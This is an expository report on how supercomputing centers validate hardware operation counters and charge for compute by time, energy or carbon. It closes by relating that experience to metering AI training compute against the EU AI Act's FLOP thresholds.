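Evans and colleagues describe validation as labor-intensive and never quite finished, partly because counter documentation is often ambiguous or incomplete. In 2014, TACC was still working out what many of Intel's counters measured. It used a counter in its tests only after trying it on test programs or learning what was wrong with it.

The most direct test is to run a program with a known number of operations. HPL, the program used for the TOP500 ranking, is convenient because it calculates its operation count from the size of the problem. Solving n linear equations by its method takes about ⅔n³ FLOP, so 30,000 equations take about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP on any machine. HPL divides this count by the running time and prints the rate.

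Bauer and colleagues ran several HPL jobs through the ordinary queue on Blue Waters, added up the counter readings from all nodes minute by minute, and compared the result with the figure HPL reported. In their single-node example, HPL reported 12.82 GFLOP/s and the counters gave 12.9, a 0.6% difference that they attribute to HPL slowing down slightly near the end. Because the jobs went through the ordinary queue, this also tested the software that processed the readings and put them in the database. For memory traffic they used STREAM, a benchmark that moves a known amount of data. STREAM measured 11,625 MB/s and the counters gave 11,356, 2.3% less.

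A test like this checks the counter only on the kind of work the program does. HPL spends most of its time multiplying blocks of matrices that fit in the cache, so its instructions seldom wait for data. A counter with Stampede's fault might count HPL's operations accurately and still overcount other programs tenfold. To find that fault, a center also needs a test that fetches its numbers from main memory, such as the list calculation used earlier to explain the roofline. That calculation takes two FLOP per result, so the count for a billion results should be 2 billion. Divisions and single-precision arithmetic need their own tests, because HPL does very little of either.

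Some events, such as cache misses, have no known correct value because their number can vary from one run of a program to the next. For these, Evans and colleagues check whether related counters agree as they should. A center could apply the same idea to Stampede's fault. A core can't complete more vector instructions than total instructions, so if the vector counter rises by 10 billion while the core completes only 4 billion instructions, the counter must be counting some instructions more than once.

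On Blue Waters, Jones and colleagues also checked the operating system's figure for how busy each node was against the processor counters, and the monitoring system's file traffic figures against Darshan's records. The comparison with Darshan was worth making because a bug had caused the monitoring software to undercount file traffic until mid-January 2016. They also confirmed that the counters' control registers had the documented settings and that the counter values were in a plausible range.

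An emulator can count a program's operations without relying on the hardware counters. Intel's Software Development Emulator records every instruction a program executes, including which elements a vector instruction skips. It works even for chips without a usable floating-point event, and Domke and colleagues used it to count the operations in their proxy programs. But it slows programs down too much to be used on a machine's daily workload, so it is better suited to short test runs.

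A programmer can also derive the number of operations from the equations, as HPL does. This is reliable for simple, regular calculations. It gets harder when the amount of work depends on the data, as in a simulation that takes smaller time steps where more is happening. The formula may also leave out real work, such as recalculating values to avoid storing them, so a mismatch between the formula and the counter doesn't necessarily mean the counter is wrong.

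### Spotting a bad job or sending a bill

Rough counts are often enough to find a badly run job, because it differs so much from a normal one. In the seven-node job on Stampede, the idle nodes took about five times as many cycles per instruction as the working one, so an error of 20% wouldn't have hidden the problem. Even with Stampede's inflated FLOP counts, the center could tell a program full of vector instructions from one with almost none.

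Mistakes also do little harm in this kind of work. TACC's consultants talked to the user first, so a wrong counter wasted a conversation or perhaps a few hours. If a job had no data, they could move on to the next one.

A bill has to be right for every job. Suppose a center charged one service unit per 10¹⁵ FLOP and used counters like Stampede's. Two projects that each performed 10¹⁸ FLOP should pay 1,000 units each. A project whose data fit in the cache would pay about that much, but one whose code kept waiting for memory could pay 10,000. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of jobs, but this error would inflate the same project's bill every time.

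The center would also need a rule for jobs without data. It could charge nothing, estimate the count from similar jobs or fall back on node-hours, and each rule would favor some users over others. Such jobs wouldn't be rare. After March 2014, Blue Waters still lacked usable summaries for about 26 million node-hours, even though those summaries didn't require processor counters.

The 0.6% difference in the HPL test suggests that inaccuracy needn't rule out billing. A good event on a well-tested chip can be precise enough for most purposes. It is harder to show that the count is equally good for untested programs and that it exists for every node of every job.

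| Fault | How it shows | Remedy | Effect on a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event counts issued instructions | A test program that waits on memory gets too high a count | Use an event for retired instructions | Some projects pay up to about ten times too much |
| The event is missing or differs between chips | The manufacturer's event list, or tests on each chip | Compare jobs only within one machine, or report another measure | The same work costs different amounts on different machines |
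| A user reprograms the counter | The control register has changed | Store the setting with each reading and restore it after the job | Part of the job has no count |
| The counter wraps | A reading is lower than the last one, but repeated wraps may leave no sign | Take readings closer together than the time to wrap | The count can be far too low |
| Jobs or nodes have no data | Comparison with the scheduler's record | Publish coverage in node-hours and treat gaps by a fixed rule | Projects pay nothing, or pay for an estimate |
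| Readings belong to another job | Duplicate job numbers, or times outside the job | Match by node and time as well as by job number | One project pays for another's work |

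## Charging for a job in node-hours

None of the counter faults in this table affects centers' current bills, because centers charge for reserved time. They may partly base the factors by which they multiply node-hours on a machine's arithmetic speed, but they don't adjust those factors for the number of operations in a particular job.

### From a test run to an award

A project first has to estimate how much time to request. NLR, the US national laboratory in Colorado formerly called NREL, suggests multiplying the hours per run by the number of nodes, the machine's charge factor and the number of runs. A test run gives the hours per run. If the test takes 6 hours on 4 nodes and the project needs 100 such runs, it should request 2,400 node-hours at a charge factor of 1.

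Tests also take machine time, so centers make small awards for preparation. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* describes "Director's Discretion" projects, which teams use to get their programs ready for the yearly competitions for large awards. A typical project gets 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, so the whole machine provides 20,000 node-hours in just over two hours.

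The XSEDE program handled requests for time on machines funded by the National Science Foundation until the ACCESS program replaced it. XSEDE (2019) describes a committee of about 60 computational scientists who met every quarter to review large requests, mainly on technical grounds. Staff also had to catch requests made in the wrong unit, since some machines used core-hours and others node-hours or GPU-hours.

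ACCESS awards most projects credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines. ACCESS's *Use credits* lists limits of 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits for the three lower award levels. A project gets half its credits at the start and the other half after a progress report. ACCESS makes the largest awards directly in each machine's unit.

### What one job costs

NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* gives the formula for Perlmutter:

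charge = nodes × hours × priority factor × node-type factor

The node-type factor is 1 for both CPU and GPU nodes, so in practice the price per node-hour depends on the queue. The following table shows the charge for a job that holds four GPU nodes for six hours:

| How the job runs | Calculation | Node-hours charged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular queue | 4 × 6 × 1 | 24 |
| Regular queue, with half the GPUs idle | 4 × 6 × 1 | 24 |
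| Premium queue | 4 × 6 × 2 | 48 |
| Premium queue, after the project has spent 20% of its allocation there | 4 × 6 × 4 | 96 |
| Preemptible queue | 4 × 2 × 1 + 4 × 4 × 0.25 | 12 |

In the preemptible queue, the scheduler may stop a job after two hours to make room for others. The project is charged the full rate for the first two hours and a quarter of that rate afterward (half on CPU nodes). One of NERSC's examples breaks this rule by applying the discount to all four hours of a job on three CPU nodes, which gives a charge of 6 node-hours instead of 9.

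The user with idle GPUs could reduce the charge by running the job on fewer nodes. If the program fits on two nodes with all their GPUs working and still takes six hours, the charge is 12 node-hours instead of 24. For smaller jobs, NERSC has a shared queue where it charges only for the fraction of a node the job reserves. A job that reserves two of a node's four GPUs for ten hours is charged 5 node-hours.

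NERSC also halves the charge for regular jobs on 128 or more GPU nodes. It charges 100 node-hours for an hour on 100 nodes but only 64 for an hour on 128. As the rule is written, a user who needs 100 nodes could reduce the charge by 36% by reserving 28 more and leaving them idle. The discount encourages large jobs, but it makes a project's charges an unreliable measure of how many node-hours it reserved, let alone how many operations it performed.

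### Rules at different centers

Other centers use similar formulas but differ in their factors and in how finely they divide a node. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* gives the simplest formula, which multiplies the nodes requested by the time between the job's start and end. The flexible queue on TACC's Frontera machine works like NERSC's preemptible queue but has a smaller discount. The scheduler can stop a job in the flexible queue after an hour, and TACC's *Running Jobs* lists a reduced rate of 0.8 service units per hour.

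The Czech center IT4Innovations runs two machines, Barbora and Karolina. Under its *Resource Accounting Policy*, the center charges for Karolina's GPU nodes by the GPU, with each GPU counting as an eighth of a node.

| Center or program | Unit | Factors | A node that the job only partly uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC, Perlmutter | Node-hour | Priority, from 0 to 4; half price for large regular jobs | Full charge, except in the shared queue |
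| OLCF, Frontier | Node-hour | None | Full charge |
| TACC | Service unit, based on the node-hour | A rate for each node type that reflects supply and demand | Full charge, since the formula counts whole nodes |
| IT4Innovations, Karolina | Node-hour | None by priority | CPU nodes: full charge; GPU nodes: charge for each GPU reserved |
| ACCESS | Credit, exchanged for each machine's own unit | An exchange rate for each machine | Depends on the machine |

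All four centers' formulas use the job's actual run time, so a user who requests an hour and finishes in half an hour is charged for half an hour. One exception is NERSC's preemptible queue, which charges for at least two hours.

A reservation uses more node-hours because the project is charged for the whole period, even when no job is running. A project that reserves 2,000 of Frontier's nodes for eight hours is charged 16,000 node-hours. NERSC also charges for time spent rebooting the reserved nodes and gives no discounts on reservations.

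OLCF encourages large jobs by giving them priority in the queue, while charging them the same rate in node-hours. Its scheduler treats a job on at least 5,645 nodes as if it had waited eight days longer than it has. Jobs from projects that have used up their allocation are treated as if they had waited 30 days less. Once a project passes 125% of its allocation, the reduction grows to 365 days and the project can run only three jobs at once. An allocation at OLCF therefore affects a project's priority in the queue but isn't a hard limit on how much it can compute.

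### When a job fails

OLCF leaves a job out of its usage total if a system failure prevents the scheduler from writing an end record. If a programming error crashes the user's program, OLCF charges the project for the time up to the crash.

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) considers refunds for system problems on request. Its *Refund Policy* typically limits them to four hours of running time, because ALCF expects programs to save their state regularly so that they can restart from the last saved point. If a system fault kills a four-node job after ten hours, the job has used 40 node-hours, but the project would typically get back no more than 16. The limit doesn't apply if the fault itself prevented the program from saving its state.

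In both cases the processors may have done hours of arithmetic before the failure. The refund corrects the project's balance, but the balance then understates how much computing the machine did.

### Rating each machine once

When a project moves unused time from one machine to another, someone has to decide how many hours on the new machine equal one hour on the old one. The National Science Foundation's programs have had to make this decision since the 1980s. They measured each machine's speed once, on a benchmark, and used the result to convert hours.

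The benchmark was LINPACK, the family of linear-algebra tests behind the TOP500 ranking. As the base, the programs chose one processor of a Cray X-MP running for one hour, which they called a normalized unit. A two-processor X-MP with a clock cycle of 8.5 nanoseconds had reached 427 MFLOP/s. The base model had a slower cycle of 9.5 nanoseconds, so its speed per processor was

427 ÷ 2 × 8.5 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 191 MFLOP/s

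Every later machine got a weighting factor relative to that processor:

weighting factor = LINPACK speed ÷ (number of processors × 191 MFLOP/s)

Ranger's factor, counting each core as a processor, is 433.2 TFLOP/s ÷ (62,976 × 191 MFLOP/s), or about 36. One core-hour on Ranger was therefore worth about 36 hours on the X-MP. XSEDE lists a slightly lower agreed factor for Ranger, 33.076.

To transfer time, staff multiplied by the old machine's factor and divided by the new one's. Kraken, a Cray in Tennessee that entered service a year after Ranger, had a factor of 44.016. A project that moved 100,000 core-hours from Ranger to Kraken would have received

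100,000 × 33.076 ÷ 44.016 ≈ 75,100 core-hours

After the transfer, Kraken charged the project by time, as it did everyone else. LINPACK operations had determined the size of the project's balance, but nobody counted the operations in its jobs.

This works well for a program that speeds up as much as LINPACK does from one machine to the next, but many memory-bound programs speed up less. Suppose the new machine is four times as fast per core on LINPACK but only twice as fast on the program a project runs. If the project transfers 1,000 core-hours, it gets 250, which do as much of its work as 500 did on the old machine, so it loses half its computing.

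XSEDE argued that LINPACK's relative speed on two machines was a reasonable guide to the relative speed of many applications, even though LINPACK reaches far higher absolute speeds than they do. As an exception, users could run their own program on both machines, and staff would convert their time at the measured ratio. XSEDE had more than 2,000 active projects in a typical year, too many for it to test every program.

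The number of processors can also be ambiguous. Blue Waters' main processors had 32 integer cores per node but only 16 floating-point units. NCSA, which ran the machine, advised counting a node as 16 cores when comparing it with newer processors and as 32 when comparing it with Kraken. Counting 32 cores instead of 16 halves the weighting factor per core on the same hardware.

### From service units to credits

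The service unit that users saw was simpler than the normalized unit. On early supercomputers, it could include charges for memory and disk space as well as processor time. As parallel machines spread, it came to mean a core-hour adjusted for queue priority.

By the time of TeraGrid, the program before XSEDE, a core-hour was worth so many X-MP hours that the normalized figures had become unwieldy. To bring the two units closer together, TeraGrid switched the base to its first clusters, whose Itanium 2 processors had a weighting factor of 21.576. One core-hour on Ranger was then worth 33.076 ÷ 21.576, or about 1.5 "TeraGrid SUs". The unit fell out of use after TeraGrid ended, partly because newer processors soon made it too small as well.

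Conversion became much harder when machines stopped charging by the core. TACC allocated Stampede2 in node-hours, and demand grew for GPUs, which centers allocated in GPU-hours. XSEDE's list gives Stampede2 a weighting factor of 3,100.881 next to a count of 367,024 processors. The factor presumably applies to a whole node, because if it applied to each processor, the machine's LINPACK speed would be about 217 PFLOP/s, which no supercomputer had reached in 2017. Anyone who used the factor with core-hours would have greatly overstated a project's computing.

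By 2019, XSEDE was taking early steps toward comparing allocations by their cost in dollars. The method divides the total cost of buying and running a machine by the units it is expected to deliver over its lifetime. If a machine costs $60 million in total and delivers 40 million node-hours, each node-hour costs $1.50. Using dollars makes it possible to add up GPU time, processor time and storage, but the total is no longer even a rough measure of operations.

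ACCESS still publishes a conversion for comparing usage, in which one credit equivalent is one CPU hour on Expanse, a machine with AMD processors at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Separately, the organization that runs each machine sets the rate at which projects can exchange credits for time on it. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* describes these rates as fixed, but a pilot program now lets the organizations change them. According to ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation*, they can adjust a rate in response to demand or offer a temporary discount to attract users to an underused machine. The dollar value on file for each machine is used only for reports and doesn't affect the exchange rate.

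Charges on Jetstream2, a cloud system on which researchers run virtual machines, are only loosely related to computing speed. One credit buys one service unit, a rate chosen for simplicity. One unit covers one virtual processor core for an hour, but each core-hour on a virtual machine with a GPU costs two units. A virtual machine that the user has stopped still costs half its normal rate.

To estimate operations from credits, an auditor would need to know which machine a project used, the exchange rate when the credits were exchanged and the machine's charging rules. Even then, the auditor would learn only how much time the project reserved, which gives at most an upper limit on the operations it performed.

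### Other units based on speed

Individual centers face the same problem when they replace a machine. NERSC has responded by changing the base of its unit. The unit was an hour on an IBM SP until 2009, when it became an hour on a Cray XT4. By 2013, according to NERSC's *How usage is charged*, the center was setting factors by typical performance relative to a newer Cray, Hopper. The base is now Perlmutter, whose CPU and GPU allocations are separate and can't be exchanged, so NERSC needs no conversion rate between them.

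IT4Innovations has gone further in the same direction. It used to allocate normalized core-hours, but projects now apply for node-hours on a particular type of node.

NLR has kept its old base. Its allocation unit refers to an hour on one node of Peregrine, an earlier machine, so that an award means the same thing from one machine to the next. NLR charges 10 units for an hour on a CPU node of its current machine, Kestrel, and 100 for a GPU node:

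| Node | Peak | Peak relative to Peregrine | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | 0.883 TFLOP/s | 1 | 1 |
| Kestrel, CPU | 8.32 TFLOP/s | 9.4 | 10 |
| Kestrel, GPU | 245.42 TFLOP/s | 278 | 100 |

The charge rate for the CPU node closely follows its peak. The GPU node has almost 30 times the peak of the CPU node but only ten times the charge rate, so one unit covers about three times as many potential FLOP on the GPU node. A program that ran only ten times as fast on the GPU node would use the same number of units on either node.

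NASA's Center for Climate Simulation also uses a unit of work, which it defines as what the smallest reservable part of a baseline system would do in one hour. The factor per node is 0.81 for its retired Haswell nodes and 4.08 for its AMD Milan nodes, five times as high. Most of the increase comes from having 126 usable cores per node instead of 28. The factor per core rose by only about 12%.

### Performance as a condition of access

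None of the charging formulas above includes a minimum FLOP rate, but some centers ask for evidence that a program suits the machine before they award time. For 2026, NERSC requires applicants for GPU node-hours to show that their code is ready to run on GPUs. ACCESS lets the organization that provides each machine decline an exchange if the machine doesn't suit the proposed work.

OLCF monitors reservations and cancels one if activity falls below 50% of the reserved resources for more than 30 minutes. "Activity" seems to mean that jobs are running on the nodes, so a program that mostly waits for memory would presumably count as active.

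Projects can also lose time by using too little of it. Under a policy for INCITE, the largest of OLCF's yearly competitions, a project that has used less than 10% of its allocation by May 1 forfeits up to 30% of what remains. In OLCF's example, a project that has used 50,000 of its 1 million core-hours loses 285,000. Time counts as used whenever a job holds nodes, so a job that holds its nodes for a week and leaves most of them idle still counts toward the 10%.

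## Why centers do not charge by measured operations

A center that counts a job's operations could bill for them. The charging policies in the last section use formulas based on time but don't explain why. Researchers who study charging, some of whom work at computing centers, offer two explanations. Any others have to be inferred from what centers and their users do.

### Two jobs of 100 node-hours

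Suppose two jobs each use 100 node-hours on nodes with a peak of 10 TFLOP/s. The first runs at 50% of peak and performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The second runs at 2% and performs 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the center charged per FLOP, the first project would pay 25 times as much as the second for the same machine time.

To express this in service units, assume the center charges one unit for the work a node does in an hour at 3% of peak, which is roughly what the SP2 and Ranger averaged:

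| Job | Node-hours | Share of peak | Charge by time | Charge by FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 100 | 50% | 100 | 1,667 |
| Second job | 100 | 2% | 100 | 67 |
| Nodes reserved but idle | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Second job, rewritten to recompute values | 80 | 5% | 80 | 133 |

If centers charged by measured operations, an idle reservation would cost nothing, even though nobody else could use those nodes. Users would have no financial reason to release nodes early or to request fewer. The Stampede user who reserved seven nodes and ran on one would have paid about the same as if they had reserved only one.

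In the last row, a programmer has made the second job faster. When memory is slow, a program can sometimes finish sooner by recalculating a value than by storing it and fetching it later. The rewritten program performs twice as many FLOP but needs only 80 node-hours. Charging by operations would double the project's bill even though the job uses 20 fewer node-hours.

The opposite policy, giving discounts or queue priority to jobs with a high FLOP rate, would let users gain by adding useless arithmetic. A memory-bound program leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time, so a loop that multiplies a few numbers already in the core could raise the rate without slowing the program much. Even a perfectly accurate counter would include these operations. None of the charging rules in the last section offers such a reward, so this is a prediction and not something centers have reported.

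### The reasons researchers give

*Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct explanation. Providers charge for everything a job reserves, however little of it the job uses, because they can't give the reserved hardware to another user.

A center that charged per FLOP would bill nothing for GPUs that a job reserved but never used. Cankur and colleagues found that 12% of four-GPU jobs on Perlmutter never used three of their GPUs. They counted 64,183 four-GPU jobs in one month, so about 7,700 jobs did this. If these jobs lasted 55 minutes, the average for a single-node job, they kept roughly 21,000 GPU-hours from other users.

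The argument also applies to hardware that does no arithmetic, such as memory. Users who leave half of a node's cores idle to give the others more memory are using all of the node's memory, and charging per FLOP would make that memory free.

If jobs can share a node, the same reasoning applies to the part each job reserves, and NERSC charges this way in its shared queue. But this reasoning shows only that centers must charge something for reserved hardware, so they could still add a charge for operations. Kamatar and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of charge for energy, billing each job for the average of what it used and what it could have used. Applied to FLOP, this method would charge the first job 75 units, the second 51 and the idle reservation 50. A typical job at 3% of peak would pay 51.5 units, of which the counters would determine only 1.5. The center would face all the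 problems of counting operations, but the counts would change a typical bill by only about 3%.

The second explanation is fairness between users. *Enabling Fair Pricing on HPC Systems with Node Sharing* (Breslow, Tiwari and colleagues, 2013) argues that users need strong guarantees that other people's jobs won't reduce the value of a service unit. Centers care about this too, because their funding depends partly on how successful and popular their machines are. When each job has its own nodes, charging by time mostly gives users that guarantee.

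Charging by time doesn't make a job's cost fully consistent, because traffic from other jobs on the network can make it take longer and therefore cost more. Charging by FLOP count would be more consistent, because a program that solves the same problem in the same way performs about the same number of operations however busy the network is.

### Reasons inferred from practice

Users can plan and check time more easily than operations. This is an inference, but the survey by Kamatar and colleagues supports it. They received 316 responses from supercomputer users, and 73% of those who answered the question knew how many node-hours their jobs used. They also found that 70% had taken steps to use fewer. Before a job starts, a center can multiply the number of nodes by the time limit and check that the project has enough node-hours left. For FLOP, the only certain upper limit is the nodes' peak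 rate multiplied by the time limit, which for the job at 2% of peak is at least 50 times what it will perform.

After a job, a user can check the hours charged against a clock. For the FLOP, the user would have to trust the center's counters or measure independently, and on Ranger an independent measurement could displace the center's own. However, users can estimate FLOP as well as hours from a test run, so their need to plan wouldn't by itself prevent a center from charging for operations.

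A second inferred reason is that operation counts are hard to compare across chips and number formats. The peaks of the two similar Intel chips that Domke and colleagues compared show why:

| Format | Knights Landing | Knights Mill | Knights Mill relative to Knights Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2,662 GFLOP/s | 1,728 GFLOP/s | 0.65 |
| 32-bit | 5,324 GFLOP/s | 13,824 GFLOP/s | 2.6 |

If a center wanted an hour at peak to cost the same on both chips, it would have to charge about 1.5 times as much per 64-bit FLOP on Knights Mill, but only about 0.4 times as much per 32-bit FLOP. It could publish a separate price for each chip and format, but it would then need counters that separate the formats, which many chips don't have, and it would have to update its prices with every new machine.

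Even on one kind of chip, it is unclear what a FLOP should cost, because the time and energy it takes can depend on its precision. *Executing high performance and energy efficient jobs on supercomputer Fugaku* (2025), a guide from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, compares 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a matrix multiplication. All three run the same loops, so they should perform the same number of FLOP. When the compiler used vector instructions, the lower-precision versions were much faster and used much less energy. At a flat price per FLOP, all three would cost the same, so a user who switched to a smaller format would save the center time and energy without saving any service units.

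The third inference is that centers don't want errors in their counts, such as Stampede's tenfold overcount, to become billing errors. According to Evans and colleagues, TACC did use its monitoring data to inform decisions about job scheduling and allocation requests, but staff can question a strange number before making those decisions.

Better counters would weaken this last reason, and a detailed price list could account for differences between formats. Idle nodes would remain a problem even if every count were exact, so they are the best reason for charging mainly by time.

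### Correcting the charge on shared nodes

Charging by time can be unfair when two jobs share a node. They compete for memory and cache, so one may slow the other down and make it cost more. Breslow and colleagues say that operators don't let jobs share nodes because of such concerns, even though earlier studies found that sharing increased total throughput by 12 to 23%. Their system, POPPA, uses processor counters to measure the slowdown and gives the affected user a discount.

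POPPA waits 200 milliseconds, then pauses every job on the node except one for about 3 milliseconds. It measures how many instructions per cycle the remaining job completes while alone, and compares this with the periods just before and after. It repeats this for each job in turn. The price is

price = rate × cores × time alone × (time alone ÷ time when sharing)

Suppose a job runs on 8 cores for 12.5 hours alongside another job. It completes 0.8 instructions per cycle, compared with 1.0 while the other job is paused, so POPPA estimates that it would have taken 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 hours alone. An ordinary time-based charge would be 8 × 12.5 = 100 core-hours, or 8 × 10 = 80 if the job had run alone. POPPA would charge 80 × 0.8 = 64 core-hours.

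Breslow and colleagues tested all pairings of 12 programs on nodes of Gordon, a supercomputer in San Diego. POPPA's estimates of running time were off by 4% on average, though the error reached about 17% for one pair. The pauses added less than 1% to running times. Compared with running alone, the average charge would have been 14% higher under ordinary time-based charging and 7.4% lower with POPPA. With perfect knowledge of the slowdown, the discount would have been 11.5%. In 23 of 144 cases, POPPA charged slightly more than the price of running alone.

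Instruction count is an imperfect measure of progress because a process waiting for a message often runs a short loop to check whether it has arrived, and each pass adds instructions without advancing the calculation. To reduce such errors, POPPA discards measurements in which the job didn't speed up when it ran alone, or in which its speed changed too much between the periods before and after it ran alone.

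POPPA avoids much of what makes FLOP hard to charge for. It compares a job only with itself on the same chip, a few milliseconds apart, so an error that affects both measurements equally cancels out. It also charges by time and uses the counters only to correct the charge. In *Fair Pricing Key to Node Sharing in HPC*, Breslow, Tiwari and Carrington (2013) add that users can easily work out how the system will charge them. Users would still depend on the center's measurements for the size of the discount. Neither article reports that a center used POPPA for real bills.

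### Charging for energy and carbon

Time-based charging gives users no direct reason to save electricity. In the survey by Kamatar and colleagues, only 27% of respondents knew how much energy their jobs used, and 12% said energy efficiency was very important when they chose a machine, compared with 46% for performance.

Their proposed energy charge is

charge = (energy used + hours × rated power) ÷ 2

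Rated power here means thermal design power, the most heat a processor is designed to give off continuously. The second term charges users for hardware they reserve but leave idle, since they would otherwise save too much by not using it.

Suppose the nodes in the earlier example are rated at 1 kW, the two jobs draw 90% and 80% of that, and an idle node draws 40%. The idle figure is realistic because idle processors drew between a third and a half of their rated power in the three center machines that Kamatar and colleagues simulated.

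| Job, 100 node-hours | Energy used | Proposed charge |
|---|---|---|
| First job, 50% of peak FLOP/s | 90 kWh | 95 |
| Second job, 2% of peak FLOP/s | 80 kWh | 90 |
| Nodes reserved but idle | 40 kWh | 70 |

The first job now costs about 6% more than the second, compared with 25 times as much under a price per FLOP. On real machines the second job could even cost more, as the higher energy use of Perlmutter's memory-bound jobs suggests. Cankur and colleagues cite other research showing that moving data to and from a GPU's memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

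Kamatar and colleagues built a prototype that sends users' functions to different computers and calculates the charge under several rules. In one test, they ran a matrix calculation on four machines. The prices in each column are relative to the cheapest machine:

| Machine | Time | Energy | Price by time and peak speed | Price by energy charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 5.20 s | 18.3 J | 1.43 | 1.00 |
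| Intel Cascade Lake node | 4.68 s | 35.8 J | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Intel Ice Lake node | 4.60 s | 19.8 J | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| AMD Zen 3 node | 5.65 s | 16.8 J | 1.36 | 1.05 |

Under the rule based on time and peak speed, the cheapest machine used more than twice as much energy as the Zen 3 node. This is a good argument for including a measurement in the price. Peak speed poorly predicts how well a particular program will perform on a machine, as projects also found when they transferred computing time between machines at exchange rates based on LINPACK.

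The prototype's energy figures are partly estimates. Intel and AMD processors report the energy they use, but when jobs share a processor, software has to divide the total between them using a model that relates each program's hardware counters to the measured power. Energy charging on shared nodes therefore also depends on counters.

Kamatar and colleagues had 90 users play a scheduling game, with limited time and a limited allocation, to see whether they would change their behavior. Players who saw only ordinary charges used 3,262 kWh on average. Showing players their energy use made no significant difference (3,142 kWh), but when charges depended on energy use, the average was 1,928 kWh, about 40% less than with ordinary charges.

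Much of that reduction came from players doing less work. Those with energy charges completed 9.7 jobs on average, compared with 14.5 for those with ordinary charges. Dividing average energy use by average jobs completed gives about 199 kWh per job with energy charges and 225 with ordinary charges, a reduction of 12%. Kamatar and colleagues also found lower energy use among players who completed the same number of jobs, so the effect seems to be real. But the 40% in their summary greatly overstates the saving for a fixed amount of work.

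They also propose a carbon charge:

charge = energy × carbon per kWh of electricity + hours × the machine's hourly manufacturing share

The manufacturing share spreads the emissions from making a machine over its life, assigning 40% of the remaining amount to each year. If making it caused 1,000 kg of emissions, users would account for 400 kg in the first year, 240 kg in the second and 144 kg in the third. The manufacturing charge for using a machine therefore falls as it ages.

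Charging for carbon, including a share of manufacturing emissions, can increase the electricity used today. In a simulation of 142,380 jobs, users who always chose the lowest carbon charge consumed 491 MWh, compared with 328 MWh for users who chose the lowest energy charge. Their emissions from electricity were nearly twice as high, but their total emissions, including the manufacturing share, were 29% lower. Kamatar and colleagues argue that using older machines for longer would eventually lead centers to buy fewer new ones, but the simulation didn't test this.

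Both charges are still at the research stage. Kamatar and colleagues tested them in the prototype, the simulations and the game, but not on a center's real allocations.

### Fugaku's rewards for low power

RIKEN has put a related idea into practice. Since April 2023, groups on Fugaku have been able to earn points by running jobs at low power. RIKEN (2024) gives the rule, in which standard power is based on the machine's average in the previous year:

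points = (node-hours × standard power − estimated energy) ÷ standard power

If a group uses 100,000 node-hours at an average of 80 W per node and the standard is 100 W, it earns 20,000 points. A group that averages more than the standard earns no points but isn't penalized. Groups can later spend their points on time in a priority queue, for which RIKEN reserved 12,288 nodes, about 7.7% of the machine. Fugaku still deducts node-hours from each group's allocation, so the points supplement time-based charging.

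Users can earn points by running in eco mode, which switches off one of the two floating-point pipelines in each core. RIKEN therefore rewards users for halving the peak FLOP/s of their nodes. This makes sense for many programs because they don't keep both pipelines busy. In RIKEN's test with vector instructions, eco mode combined with a higher clock rate was faster than the normal setting and used less power. Without vector instructions, the combination was slower and used about the same energy. The combination has been the default since April 2025.

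RIKEN (2025) reports that 161 projects earned points in the first half of the 2023 fiscal year and 170 in the second. Average power per node fell from 97.69 W to 94.07 W between the two halves, and RIKEN reports a 6.86% reduction from the year before. There was no comparison group, so changes in the workload could account for some of these reductions. But groups that earned points clearly chose different settings. In the second half, about 39% of their jobs combined eco mode with the higher clock rate, compared with about 2% in the other groups.

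The reward was valuable to those who used it. In the second spending period, ordinary jobs waited about 19 minutes in the priority queue and more than nine hours outside it. Most groups turned off the power-saving settings for most of their priority jobs, presumably to get the best performance. According to RIKEN's later guide, groups redeemed few of their points in the 2024 fiscal year, and RIKEN is considering an easier system.

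The formula rewards low power, even when a job uses more energy as a result. Suppose a job draws the standard 100 W for ten hours and earns no points. With slower settings, it draws 70 W but takes 16 hours, so it uses 12% more energy yet earns 4.8 points per node. If a point is worth about one node-hour, the six extra node-hours would normally outweigh those points. But unused hours on Fugaku expire every half-year, so a group with hours to spare could still benefit from the slower settings.

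### Energy compared with FLOP

Energy is easier to charge for than FLOP mainly because a kilowatt-hour means the same on every chip and in every number format. Idle nodes also use some energy, so a user who reserves nodes and leaves them idle still pays something. Useless arithmetic raises the user's bill, whereas a scheme that rewarded high FLOP/s would encourage it. The center also has to buy the electricity, so an energy charge tracks one of its costs. Fugaku's users can already see both node time and energy in their accounts.

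Energy has a disadvantage that a good FLOP count wouldn't have, because processors of the same model can draw different amounts of power for the same work. RIKEN expects Fugaku's chips to differ by 20 to 30 W, a large fraction of the average of about 95 W per node. To avoid penalizing groups for the nodes they happen to get, it estimates each job's energy from how the job used the hardware and treats all the chips as identical. A count of retired floating-point instructions needs no such correction, because the same program running the same calculation should give the same count on every chip of that model.

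## Using the precedent to judge a meter for AI compute

An AI compute meter would have to establish how many operations it took to train a particular model. A regulator would then compare that total with a legal threshold. Supercomputing centers have counted operations for decades, but they have never had to prove a total to an outsider.

In the EU, the main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high-impact capabilities" and so could pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3%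 of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission originally proposed 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

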